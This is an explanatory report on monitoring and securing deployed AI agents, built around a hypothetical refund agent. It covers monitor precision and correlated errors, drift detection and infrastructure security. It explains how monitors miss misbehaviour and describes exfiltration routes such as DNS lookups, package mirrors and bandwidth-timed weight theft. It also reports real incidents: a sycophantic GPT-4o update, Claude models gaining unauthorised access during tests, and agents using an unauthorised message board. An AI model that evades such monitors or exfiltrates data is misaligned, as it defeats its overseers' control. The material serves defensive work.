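People are the most expensive monitors, and they can be poor ones when they have to approve many routine requests in a row. Anthropic's August 2026 report describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and approved an agent's commands. At one point, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

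Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. The decline over a session is therefore more informative than the exact percentages. The decline also fits what Anthropic found in real use, where people approve 97% of individual requests but reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. This difference doesn't prove that people review plans better, since plans may contain more to disagree with. Still, it suggests asking staff for a few meaningful decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

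The employee who approved the blender refund in 14 seconds was in much the same position as the testers. If the retailer wants human approval to be a real control, it has to limit how many cases each person reviews as well as improve the approval screen.

### Ten harmful sessions in a million

Suppose that ten of the refund agent's million daily sessions are seriously harmful. A monitor has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%, which sounds accurate. It flags

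10 × 0.90 = 9 harmful sessions

999,990 × 0.001 ≈ 1,000 harmless sessions

Of the 1,009 sessions the monitor flags each day, 9 are harmful, a precision of about 0.9%. Reviewing them all at five minutes each would take 84 hours a day. After a few days, reviewers would probably start to dismiss flags without reading them properly.

When harmful events are rare enough, even a small false-positive rate produces far more false alarms than real ones. This is called the base-rate problem. Before monitoring, the odds that a session is harmful are about 1 to 100,000. A flag multiplies those odds by the recall divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.90 / 0.001 = 900. The odds that a flagged session is harmful are therefore 900 to 100,000, or about 1 to 111.

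Operators can improve this by sending the flagged sessions to a slower and more accurate second stage. Suppose the second stage flags 95% of the harmful sessions it receives and 2% of the harmless ones. It then passes reviewers an average of 8.55 harmful sessions and 20 harmless ones a day. Precision rises to about 30%, and review takes 2.4 hours a day. The two stages together catch 85.5% of harmful sessions, slightly fewer than the first stage alone, because the second stage can only discard flags.

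The arrangement also saves computing. If it cost one cent to have a model review a session, reviewing all one million sessions would cost 10,000 dollars a day, while reviewing only the 1,009 flagged ones would cost about 10 dollars.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

The result depends on the second stage keeping its 2% false-positive rate on the sessions that the first stage flagged. Many of these sessions contain something that looks suspicious, such as a customer joking that she is robbing the shop, and the same joke may mislead the second stage. A second stage that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary sessions might wrongly flag 40% of the sessions it receives from the first stage.

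| Monitoring | Harmful sessions flagged | Harmless sessions flagged | Precision | Daily review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |
| Second stage flags 2% of the first stage's false alarms | 8.55 | 20 | 30% | 2.4 hours |
| Second stage flags 40% of them | 8.55 | 400 | 2.1% | 34 hours |
| Second stage makes exactly the same decisions as the first | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 84 hours |

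The retailer should therefore measure the second stage on sessions that the first has already flagged. In Anthropic's published figures, the fast check blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and the complete system 0.4%, so the second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms. It also released about 11% of the dangerous actions that the fast check had caught. Both stages use the same model and almost the same instructions, which suggests that a second stage can be useful without using a different model.

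When two monitors check every session and either can raise a flag, the second adds little if their errors are correlated, because it misses the same cases as the first. Similarly, a second model that checks a refund agent's replies adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent.

In Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, the automatic reviewer allowed 116 of the dangerous commands. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the reviewer's, they should have caught about 16 of those (13.6%), but they caught six. Adding a human check to the automatic one would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

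Monitors with different inputs are more likely to make different mistakes. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, a language-model judge caught every case in which the agent drifted from its goal, but only 18% of cases in which corrupted material had entered the agent's working text. A telemetry monitor caught all of the corruption cases. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* reports a correlation of 0.41 between the scores of its two detectors, and each caught failures that the other missed. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biological misuse separately from its classifiers, so that the two are less likely to fail together.

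### Blocking an action or reviewing it later

A monitor can check an action before it happens, run alongside the agent with the power to pause it, or review the session afterwards.

| Timing | Delay | Cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the action | Every checked action waits | The monitor must be fast, and false alarms interrupt honest customers | The whole harm, if the monitor catches it |
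| Alongside the agent | None until a flag | The monitor can be slower, but must keep up with the agent | Later steps, but perhaps not the one that raised the flag |
| After the session | None | The operator can use slower models, quiet hours and samples | Repetition, and any harm that somebody can undo |

Partnership on AI's *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents* recommends basing decisions about monitoring on how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and how much freedom the agent's design allows it. The report counts financial transactions and sent messages as irreversible, and the refund agent produces both. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agent.

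The retailer can turn part of this advice into a calculation. Let q be the probability that a flagged refund is wrongful, L the amount, v the share of it that the retailer could recover later, and D the cost of wrongly delaying an honest customer. Holding the refund is worthwhile when

q × (1 − v) × L > (1 − q) × D

Suppose that all the flagged sessions involve refunds, that D is two dollars, and that the retailer can recover nothing. With the first stage alone, q is 0.9%, and holding a refund is worthwhile only if the refund exceeds about 222 dollars. With both stages, q is 30%, and the minimum falls to less than five dollars. If the retailer could recover half the money later, both minimums would double. The retailer should therefore hold an 89-dollar refund for a blender if both stages flag it, but not if only the first does.

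The two-dollar figure leaves out customers for whom a delay is serious, such as the one waiting for the price of a wheelchair. For disclosures of personal data, v is zero and L may be very large, so a blocking check is worthwhile even if its precision is low.

Operators can combine checks that run at different times so that few customers notice any delay. For higher-risk uses of Astra, OpenAI runs activation classifiers as the model writes. If they detect a suspicious pattern, the system pauses its output while a separate check decides whether the content is harmful, so only flagged conversations are delayed. A warning can sometimes also come early enough for a person to act. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* cites a monitor for self-driving cars that gave 15.84 seconds' notice of violations without false alarms.

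False alarms matter more when an agent takes many actions. If a monitor wrongly blocks 0.4% of actions, independently of one another, an agent that takes 200 actions has a 55% chance of at least one wrongful block. Anthropic therefore has the agent look for a safer method after a block instead of ending the session. The system turns to the user only after three blocks in a row or 20 in total. Suppliers should specify whether a false-positive rate is per action or per session, because the same figure can mean very different amounts of interruption.

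People may also abandon a monitor that interrupts them too often. OpenAI accepted slightly lower recall in its automatic code reviewer to get fewer false alarms, because users bypass slow or noisy checks. This trade-off is reasonable when users can switch the monitor off and other checks remain. It is harder to justify for a payment limit, which the customer can't switch off.

### Monitoring at OpenAI

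OpenAI has also monitored the coding agents that its staff use. In the system it described earlier in 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking, then its most capable model for this task, reviewed the full conversation from each session afterwards, including the agent's reasoning and tool calls. OpenAI said that the system covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, that most of the rest came from bespoke or local setups, and that the more severe cases reached human reviewers within 30 minutes.

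SecurityBrief New Zealand, a technology news site, reported that the system monitored tens of millions of sessions in its first five months and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them caused by OpenAI's own tests. No real session reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming.

A thousand alerts in five months is about seven a day, few enough for people to examine properly. The number could be low because the agents behaved well or because the monitor missed most of their misbehaviour. The monitor flagged every case that employees had reported separately, and found others. This is some evidence of good recall, but employees probably report the obvious cases, and the monitor could still miss subtler ones.

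Severity levels keep the reviewers' workload manageable. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI had it redo the last step of 54,218 past coding tasks in simulation, and ran its monitor on the results. The monitor flagged 34 tasks (0.063%) at severity 3 or above on a scale from 0 to 4, and 13.62% at severity 1 or 2. At five minutes each, people could review the 34 in less than three hours, but would need about 615 hours for those at severity 1 or 2. OpenAI says severity 4 has only ever appeared as a false positive or in synthetic tests. The base-rate calculation predicts this pattern for a very rare event, so reviewers should expect the first severity-4 alerts to be false alarms and investigate them anyway.

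The outside evaluator METR obtained access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to non-public information about how the companies used them. For its first Frontier Risk Report, METR studied the models' capabilities, alignment and monitoring, according to its *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June. METR considered it plausible that agents used inside AI companies could have started a small "rogue deployment", in which agents operate on their own without any person knowing, and that they had a motive to try. METR also tests how detection depends on the relative strength of the agent and its monitor, as its *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes. A recall figure measured on one agent may therefore not apply to a stronger one.

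OpenAI now runs a similar monitor on customers' use of Astra with tools. It works alongside the agent and can pause or end a conversation, though OpenAI acknowledges that it may miss misbehaviour or intervene only after the harm is done. Some of its protection depends on how the customer connects to the model. If the retailer's agent ran on Astra and sent each request separately, with no lasting conversation identifier, OpenAI could still raise alerts but could not link the requests into one session or pause it automatically. OpenAI does not apply the monitor to Astra in its Chat Completions interface, where the model cannot reason and use tools at the same time. The retailer's engineers would therefore have to choose an interface that supports pausing and arrange for alerts to reach someone who can suspend refunds.

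## Detecting gradual and silent deterioration

A monitor can pause a conversation only if something in it looks wrong, but some failures are visible only across thousands of sessions. Suppose a retailer's AI system grants 200,000 refunds a day, and the share that are wrongful rises from 1.0% to 1.5%. Each wrongful refund looks like those from last month, but there are now 1,000 more a day. At 50 dollars each, the increase costs the retailer 50,000 dollars a day. Engineers use the term "drift" for such changes in a system's inputs or in the quality of its results, whether gradual or sudden.

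### Five causes of drift

| Cause | Example at the refund agent | Measurement that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers or their messages change | After the holidays, many people return gifts that somebody else bought | The mix of products, languages and refund reasons, compared with the period when the retailer tested the agent |
| The developer updates the model | The new version accepts vaguer descriptions of damage | A fixed set of test cases, rerun every day, with results grouped by model version |
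| A server is faulty | One machine in 50 corrupts long order histories | The same test cases sent to every server, with results grouped by server |
| Somebody edits the standing instructions | A new line asks for shorter replies, so the agent asks fewer questions about the damage | The same test cases run before and after each edit |
| Staff come to over-rely on the agent | Employees approve almost every refund it proposes | Wrongful refunds planted in the approval queue, and the share that staff reject |

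The fixed test cases help separate these causes. If the agent's score on them falls, something in the system has probably changed. If the score holds steady while wrongful refunds rise in real traffic, the engineer should look first at the customers and the staff. She can't rule out the system, though, because the test cases may not cover the part that changed.

Over-reliance is the hardest of the five to measure. Attendees at the NIST workshops asked how to document "interpretive drift", meaning changes in people's behaviour as they use a system, and Rao and colleagues list it as a gap in current practice. The share of refunds that staff reject falls both when the agent improves and when employees stop reading. Planting refunds that staff should reject removes this ambiguity. If staff caught 45 of 50 planted refunds in March and only 30 of 50 in September, they are checking less carefully,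 even if the agent has also improved. The payment software must block any planted refunds that staff approve.

### When the correct answer comes late or never

To calculate a rate of wrongful refunds, the retailer can use the warehouse's inspections, which settle many cases but only after the parcel arrives. Honest customers probably send their parcels back sooner than fraudsters, who may send nothing at all, so the first inspections will make any day's refunds look better than they were. The retailer should compare refunds of the same age, for example 14 days after payment, and count the parcels that have not arrived.

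Staff can get a faster estimate by auditing a random sample of the previous day's refunds. They will miss some false claims that they could detect only by inspecting the parcel, so the retailer should later check a portion of their decisions against the warehouse's findings.

Operators may never learn that a refusal was wrong, because many customers give up. Complaints are a poor guide to wrongful refusals. Workshop attendees told Rao and colleagues that most people ignore pop-up surveys and that unhappy people are more likely to answer. A random audit of refusals avoids that bias, though staff still have to judge a customer's claim from photographs and text.

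Other measurements, such as the share of sessions that end in a refund, the average refund amount, or how often customers ask for a human, can be tracked without knowing the correct answers. They can show that something has changed, but not that the system has got worse. A bad batch of blenders, for example, should raise the refund rate even if the system is working correctly. These figures are most useful for deciding when to audit a larger sample.

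*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) cites a review in which only 9% of the AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after deployment. The paper argues for tests that need few correct answers for comparison and have known error rates. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations*, reports on a survey of 2,050 IT and engineering professionals by Splunk, which sells monitoring software. In that survey, 56% could not measure the quality of their agents' output.

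### The cumulative sum chart

Once the retailer has a daily figure, it needs a rule for telling a real rise from an unlucky day. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, does this by adding up small excesses until they are too large to be chance. E. S. Page developed it in the 1950s for quality control in factories. The formula is

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

with an alarm when S exceeds h. Here x(t) is today's rate of wrongful refunds and m is the normal rate. The allowance k is the excess that the retailer tolerates on any one day, and h is the total at which it investigates. S starts at zero and never goes below it. Without that floor, a few good months would build up a large negative total, and a later rise would have to cancel it before anybody heard an alarm.

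For the refund agent, m is 1.0%, k is 0.25 percentage points and h is 1.0 percentage points.

| Day | Wrongful refunds | Calculation | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 1.0% | 0 + 1.0 − 1.0 − 0.25 = −0.25, so S stays at 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.5% | 0 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 1.5% | 0.25 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.5% | 0.50 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 0.75 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 | 1.00 |
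| 5 | 1.5% | 1.00 + 1.5 − 1.0 − 0.25 | 1.25 |

S reaches the limit after four days and exceeds it on the fifth. A fixed alarm at 2% would never go off if the rate stayed at 1.5%.

The chart also gives a rough date for the change, the day after S was last at zero. The engineer can then look up what her company or its suppliers altered around that date. The wait for correct answers adds to the chart's own delay. If the retailer used the 14-day warehouse figures, the alarm would come 19 days after the rise began.

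The university course *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) recommends setting the allowance, k, at half the rise to be detected, because no other value detects that rise faster at the same rate of false alarms. The retailer wants to detect a rise of 0.5 points, so k is 0.25.

### Speed and false alarms

Real daily figures vary by chance even when nothing has changed. If staff audit n refunds a day and 1% are wrongful, the standard deviation of the daily rate (its typical distance from the average) is

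√(0.01 × 0.99 / n)

With 1,600 audits a day, the standard deviation is 0.25 percentage points. The chart would then take just under five days on average to detect the rise, and its false alarms would be more than ten years apart. But at five minutes per audit, the work would take 133 hours a day. With 400 audits it would take 33 hours, but the standard deviation would double and a false alarm would occur about every six weeks. The retailer could make false alarms rarer by raising h, but the chart would then take longer to detect the rise.

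Fixed thresholds do worse on the same data. With 1,600 audits a day, the observed rate would exceed a 2% threshold by chance on about one day in 20 after the rise. If the retailer lowered the threshold to 1.25% to catch the rise sooner, it would get a false alarm on roughly one normal day in eight.

*Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models by detecting change-points* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2024) measured the trade-off on a program that looks for breast cancer. The FDA-led team drew 100 archived mammogram exams of patients without cancer for each simulated day. After 60 days, they applied a noise-removing filter to the images, as a hospital might after a software change. The share of exams that the program correctly called healthy rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, about one and a half standard deviations. The team ran this simulation 1,000 times for each pair of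 settings.

| k, in standard deviations | h, in standard deviations | Average delay | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 3.1 days | 285 days |
| 0.5 | 5 | 4.1 days | 990 days |
| 1 | 4 | 7.1 days | 14,979 days |
| 1 | 5 | 8.9 days | No false alarms |

The 14,979-day figure is a loose estimate because it rests on about four false alarms in 60,000 simulated days. Small changes take much longer to detect. In a separate simulation, a drop of 0.6 standard deviations took an average of 26.5 days to detect, even with settings that gave a false alarm every 404 days.

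A follow-up study, *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Prathapan, Samala and colleagues, 2026), charted the share of exams the program called negative, which can be measured without knowing the correct answers. The chart detected a change of 1.5 standard deviations in five days on average, with 293 days between false alarms. Both studies used archived images and an abrupt, artificial change, so they show how the chart behaves under known conditions, not how well it would work in a hospital. The free tool *AIM-CU* calculates settings from the false-alarm rate an operator is willing to accept.

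An operator who keeps many charts needs each one to give fewer false alarms. If each of 50 servers had its own chart, and each chart gave a false alarm every 293 days, the operator would get one about every six days.

Prathapan and colleagues point out that the chart also needs an initial period in which the system is working properly, to set the baseline m. If the retailer measured m while a server was faulty, it would treat the fault as normal. Updating m too readily causes a similar problem. Suppose wrongful refunds rise by 0.1 points a month and the retailer resets m each month to the previous month's rate. The excess never reaches 0.25, so S stays near zero while the rate more than doubles in a year. With m fixed at 1.0%, the alarm would come in the third month.

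Starting with GPT-5.1, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often in their metaphors, a harmless case of gradual change. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that no failing evaluation drew attention to the habit, and that it became obvious only over several generations. Comparing each new version with a fixed old one, as well as with its predecessor, would make such trends easier to see.

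### Anthropic's three infrastructure bugs

In August and early September 2025, three separate bugs lowered the quality of Claude's answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how the company's checks missed each one.

The first bug began on 5 August, when the system sent 0.8% of requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers greatly increased that share, which peaked at 16% in one hour on 31 August. The second bug, which began on 25 August, occasionally inserted Thai or Chinese characters into English replies, or obvious errors into code. The third came from new code for choosing the next word, which exposed a hidden fault in a compiler. This fault sometimes made the system drop the most probable word. A workaround had concealed the fault since December 2024,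 but engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the cause.

Anthropic tested changes with benchmarks and safety evaluations, and released them to small groups first. Its evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The evaluations were also noisy, and a fault that affects few requests barely changes an average. For example, if 0.8% of requests were misrouted and those requests succeeded 40% of the time instead of 80%, overall success would fall from 80% to 79.7%. Grouping the same results by server type would show a drop of 40 percentage points.

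Once a server had handled a request, it usually handled the follow-ups too, so some users got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one misrouted message. Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback, and it started investigating only late in the month. Its privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read, and it had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's traffic change.

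The company fixed the routing on 4 September and reversed the other changes between 2 and 12 September. It developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and added tests for unexpected characters. It promised to run quality evaluations continuously on production systems, and to build better tools for investigating users' reports without weakening their privacy. The production evaluations are probably the most important of these measures, since a test on a correctly configured machine cannot reveal that real traffic is going elsewhere.

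### A prompt edit that passed its tests

Seven months later, Anthropic had a similar problem in Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints in March and April 2026 to three changes: a lower default for how long the model reasons, a bug that kept deleting its earlier reasoning, and a new line in its standing instructions. The line limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final replies to 100 words unless the task needed more. Anthropic released the new line on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing found no decline.

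Engineers then removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One of these showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the line on 20 April. A drop that small is hard to detect. If it means three percentage points and the model normally passes 80% of tasks, each version would have to run about 2,800 tasks for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual 5% significance level. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number.

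Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on every edit to these instructions and plans gradual releases for any change that might make the model less capable. It also wants more of its staff to use exactly the version that customers get. The recurrence is some evidence that the 2025 improvements were too narrow, although these faults were in the product, not in the servers behind the model.

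When users of OpenAI's coding agent reported a decline in 2025, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) found shifts in behaviour over time and several smaller problems, but no single large fault.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

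OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Before release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy. OpenAI had only the testers' impressions to weigh against the good results, and it released the update.

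The measurement itself was misleading here, so a better statistical test would not have helped. OpenAI's trials with small groups of users rely on figures such as thumbs-up ratings and preferences between answers. If a model learns to please people, those figures can improve while its advice gets worse. Similarly, if the refund agent paid every claim, customer satisfaction would rise and a cumulative sum chart of complaints would stay at zero. The retailer therefore needs at least one measurement that doesn't depend on customer satisfaction, such as the warehouse's inspections.

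OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April and monitored early use and user feedback over the weekend. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the model's system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

It then added sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committed to blocking releases over behavioural problems even when the evidence is only qualitative. It also planned optional early trials for users willing to give direct feedback, and promised to announce even subtle updates. Announcements are especially useful to deployers, because a retailer that knows when its supplier changed the model can compare that date with the day its own chart began to rise.

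## Securing the running system and the cloud and hardware beneath it

When a supplier announces an update, the retailer can compare the date with its own chart, but an intruder would change the system without notice and might also disable the alerts that would reveal the intrusion. The table lists what an intruder could steal or alter in a system like the refund agent, and how each theft or change would affect safety.

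| Asset | What an intruder could do | Effect on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Run a private copy of the model | The developer's classifiers, monitors and off switch do not act on that copy |
| Credentials, such as passwords and access keys | Act as the agent or as an engineer | Permission checks approve his requests |
| Tools and data | Change an order record or the returns policy | The agent pays wrongful refunds because its information is false |
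| Software dependencies, meaning code that others wrote | Run his own program with the agent's permissions | Earlier test results no longer describe the running system |
| Monitors and alerts | Raise a threshold or switch off an alert | Harm continues and nobody knows |

The developer has to protect the weights, since the retailer never holds them. RAND (2024) interviewed 32 experts about how to prevent the theft of weights. Anyone without the weights would have to repeat the training, which reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who has them needs only the model's architecture, which the weights may reveal, and enough computing power to run the model. RAND cites an estimate that running it costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

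### Outside intruders and the agent itself

Dehghantanha's survey lists five kinds of adversary: outsiders who write to the agent, people who plant instructions in material it reads, suppliers of tampered components, insiders, and anyone who has taken over a service the agent relies on. Several of them don't need to break into the retailer's computers because they can get the agent to act for them, using permissions the retailer gave it.

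The survey therefore treats the model as an untrusted source of code, so other software must check its output before anything runs. The same check works when the agent exceeds its task without having been tricked. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) class a misaligned model as a distinct kind of insider threat in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard for protecting the most advanced models. They expect the defences against it to overlap substantially with those against foreign governments.

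### Separate, short-lived credentials

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the permissions needed for its task. A retailer would violate this principle by giving its refund agent one permanent key to the whole order database and the payment service. It could instead run a credential service that issues a separate, temporary credential for each job.

| Credential | What it permits | How long it lasts |
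|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Reading the logged-in customer's orders | 15 minutes, renewable during the session |
| Refund | One refund on one order, up to the price paid, with an approval number if it exceeds 200 dollars | One use within two minutes |
| Logging | Adding entries, but not reading or deleting them | Until the container shuts down |
| Suspension | An engineer stopping the refund tool | One hour after she logs in |
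| Payment limit | Changing the daily limit, with two people's approval | One change |

The retailer's software holds these credentials and attaches them to the agent's tool calls. They never enter the model's input, so no customer message can cause it to reveal one.

A short lifetime limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential, and a narrow scope limits what he can do with it in that time. At 100 lookups a second, a thief could read 90,000 orders with a credential that opens every order and lasts 15 minutes. If the credential opens only one customer's orders, he can read only hers, however long it lasts. For customer data, the retailer should therefore narrow the scope first and then shorten the lifetime.

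The credential service becomes a prime target, because anyone who controls it can issue any credential. Dehghantanha lists the storage and issuing of credentials among the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system. The retailer should run this service on separate machines and let the agent's software request only the first three credentials in the table.

Anthropic had a failure of this kind in 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get an access key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Mythos Preview, among Anthropic's most capable, which ran for contractors without the classifiers that block biological misuse for about two weeks. Nobody took model weights or customer data.

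Anthropic learned of the incident from an outside tip, after the route had been open for several weeks. It then contained the incident within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. Making keys expire daily would not have fixed the flaw, since the contractors could have used it again to get another key, but each new key would have created another event that monitoring could have detected.

### Isolating what the agent runs

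Isolation limits what the agent can do on the machine where it runs, just as credentials limit what it can ask other services to do. The refund agent doesn't need to run commands, so the retailer should not give it a tool for that. The software around the agent still has to process text and photographs from strangers, and a flaw in that software could let an intruder run their own code. Dehghantanha cites a study that found 19 such flaws in 11 frameworks for building AI applications.

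Containers on one machine share the core of its operating system, so a flaw in that core can let a program escape from its container. A virtual machine has its own operating system, and an intruder must also defeat the software that separates that virtual machine from others on the same hardware. The retailer could open customers' photographs in a virtual machine that has no credentials or network connection. It should run the payment limit, the monitors and the log collector on other machines, so that code that escapes from the agent's container cannot reach them.

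Engineers can approve each software dependency by its exact version and hash, and configure the machine to run nothing else. Thiergart and colleagues would require signed, tested code on every machine with direct access to the weights of the most sensitive models. These controls stop someone from replacing an approved program later, but they don't help if the program was already malicious when the engineers approved it.

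Isolation also depends on correct configuration. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had deliberately removed the models' safeguards against computer attacks, and a mistake in another company's test environment had left them connected to the internet. In a separate test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 also took unauthorised actions online, but this was not a failure of isolation because the testers had deliberately given it internet access.

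Anthropic has since hardened its own test environments and added monitoring. It also sets requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without these safeguards. A retailer that lets a contractor test its refund agent has the same problem on a smaller scale and should apply its own network rules to the contractor's copy.

### Direct and indirect routes out

Egress is network traffic that leaves a protected environment. The usual control is to block every destination except the few that the system needs. The refund agent's software needs to reach only the developer's model service, the order database, the payment service and the log store.

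A service that an agent is permitted to use may have access to the internet. Many companies keep an internal store of approved software packages, and some of these stores fetch missing packages from outside on request. An agent with access to such a store could contact an outside server by asking for a package with the right name. A shared folder or an email service can provide a similar route. Agents can also communicate with one another, as they did on an unauthorised message board in the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident.

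Address lookups are easy to overlook. Before a program can contact a server by name, it has to ask a lookup service for the server's address. An intruder inside the agent's container can put stolen data into the name, and the lookup service will pass the question on to a server that he runs. If each question carries 150 bytes and he sends 100 a second, he can remove

150 × 100 × 86,400 ≈ 1.3 gigabytes a day

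At one kilobyte per customer, that is 1.3 million records a day through a service that the network rules appear to make harmless. The retailer can close this route by limiting the lookup service to the four permitted names.

Engineers can find such routes by checking what each permitted service can contact and whether the agent controls any of the content it forwards, then repeating the check for those destinations. One route will always remain, because the agent has to reply to customers. No network rule would block an ordinary reply that contained a stranger's address, so the narrow lookup credential protects against that.

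### How long it takes to steal a terabyte

Limits on the amount of outgoing traffic work best for protecting large files, such as model weights. RAND assumed in 2024 that a leading model's weights take up terabytes and would keep growing. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so copying it takes 8 trillion seconds divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Outgoing speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
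|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | 2.2 hours |
| 100 megabits a second | 22 hours |
| 10 megabits a second | 9.3 days |
| 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

At 10 gigabits a second, the thief will probably have finished before anyone reads the alert. At 10 megabits, the developer has nine days to notice him. The limit does not stop the theft, so it is useful only if somebody is watching for one. Suppose that the developer needs three days to detect and stop a theft. The limit must then be below

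8,000,000,000,000 / (3 × 86,400) ≈ 31 megabits a second

and lower still if the thief can compress the weights or has a use for part of them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about such limits. Some called them an extremely useful measure that need not interfere much with legitimate work, while others said they were ineffective and would severely disrupt it. The amount of legitimate traffic may explain part of the disagreement. If the refund agent writes 1,000 tokens per session at four bytes each, the model's output for a million sessions a day is 4 gigabytes (GB). With a limit just above that level, stealing a terabyte (TB) of weights would take about 250 days. But a developer with 1,000 customers of this size sends 4 TB a day, and at that rate a thief could copy the weights in six hours.

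The developer could split its service into 100 groups of machines, each with its own copy of the weights and its own limit of 40 GB a day. A thief with access to one group would need 25 days to copy the weights. With access to all 100, he could copy a different hundredth of the weights from each and again finish in six hours. The groups therefore need separate administrators and credentials as well as separate limits.

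Thiergart and colleagues propose a limit of this kind for what they call weight enclaves, isolated groups of machines that hold the most sensitive models. Hardware would enforce the limit even if an intruder had defeated every other measure. To save bandwidth, the developer could remove the model's written reasoning inside the enclave and send out only the answer. Larger transfers would have to travel on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites.

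None of this protects small secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that someone can pass on a valuable training method in a brief conversation or read it from a screen. A limit on outgoing data also does little against distillation, in which a rival trains a new model on the existing model's answers, because those answers are the service's normal output.

### Watching the control plane

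If software enforces the outgoing limit, an intruder with an administrator's password could raise it from 10 megabits to 10 gigabits a second and copy out the weights in 13 minutes. The developer would need to detect the change to the limit before much data had moved. Several other control-plane changes should trigger alerts for similar reasons.

| Change | What it might mean |
|---|---|
| A new or wider permission | The intruder is giving himself access that will survive a password change |
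| A new machine, especially in a region the company doesn't use | He needs somewhere to collect stolen data, or is running his own work at the company's expense |
| A new network path or a higher outgoing limit | He is preparing to remove data |
| A disk copy shared with another account | He is taking the data through the cloud provider's own systems, without using the machine's network connection |
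| Logging or an alert switched off | He is hiding what comes next |

Legitimate engineers make the same changes every day, so an alert on each one would produce mostly false alarms. Suppose the retailer's account has 400 changes a day, and an automatic deployment program makes 395 of them from requests that a second engineer has reviewed. The retailer can limit alerts to the five made by hand. An intruder would then have to get a change through the deployment program to avoid an alert, so the retailer should protect that program as carefully as the payment limit and compare the changes it makes with those the reviewers approved.

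An alert is too slow for the most dangerous changes, because an engineer may need ten minutes to wake up and log in at three in the morning. The control plane should block any attempt to raise the outgoing limit or switch off logging until a second person has confirmed the change. This is less convenient for the engineers, and they will need an emergency procedure for when the second person does not answer. Using that procedure should trigger an alert.

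AI developers also have to watch their own staff and the models working alongside them. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027. It plans to use AI to search those records for security threats and for worrying behaviour by insiders, whether people or models.

### Confidential computing and attestation

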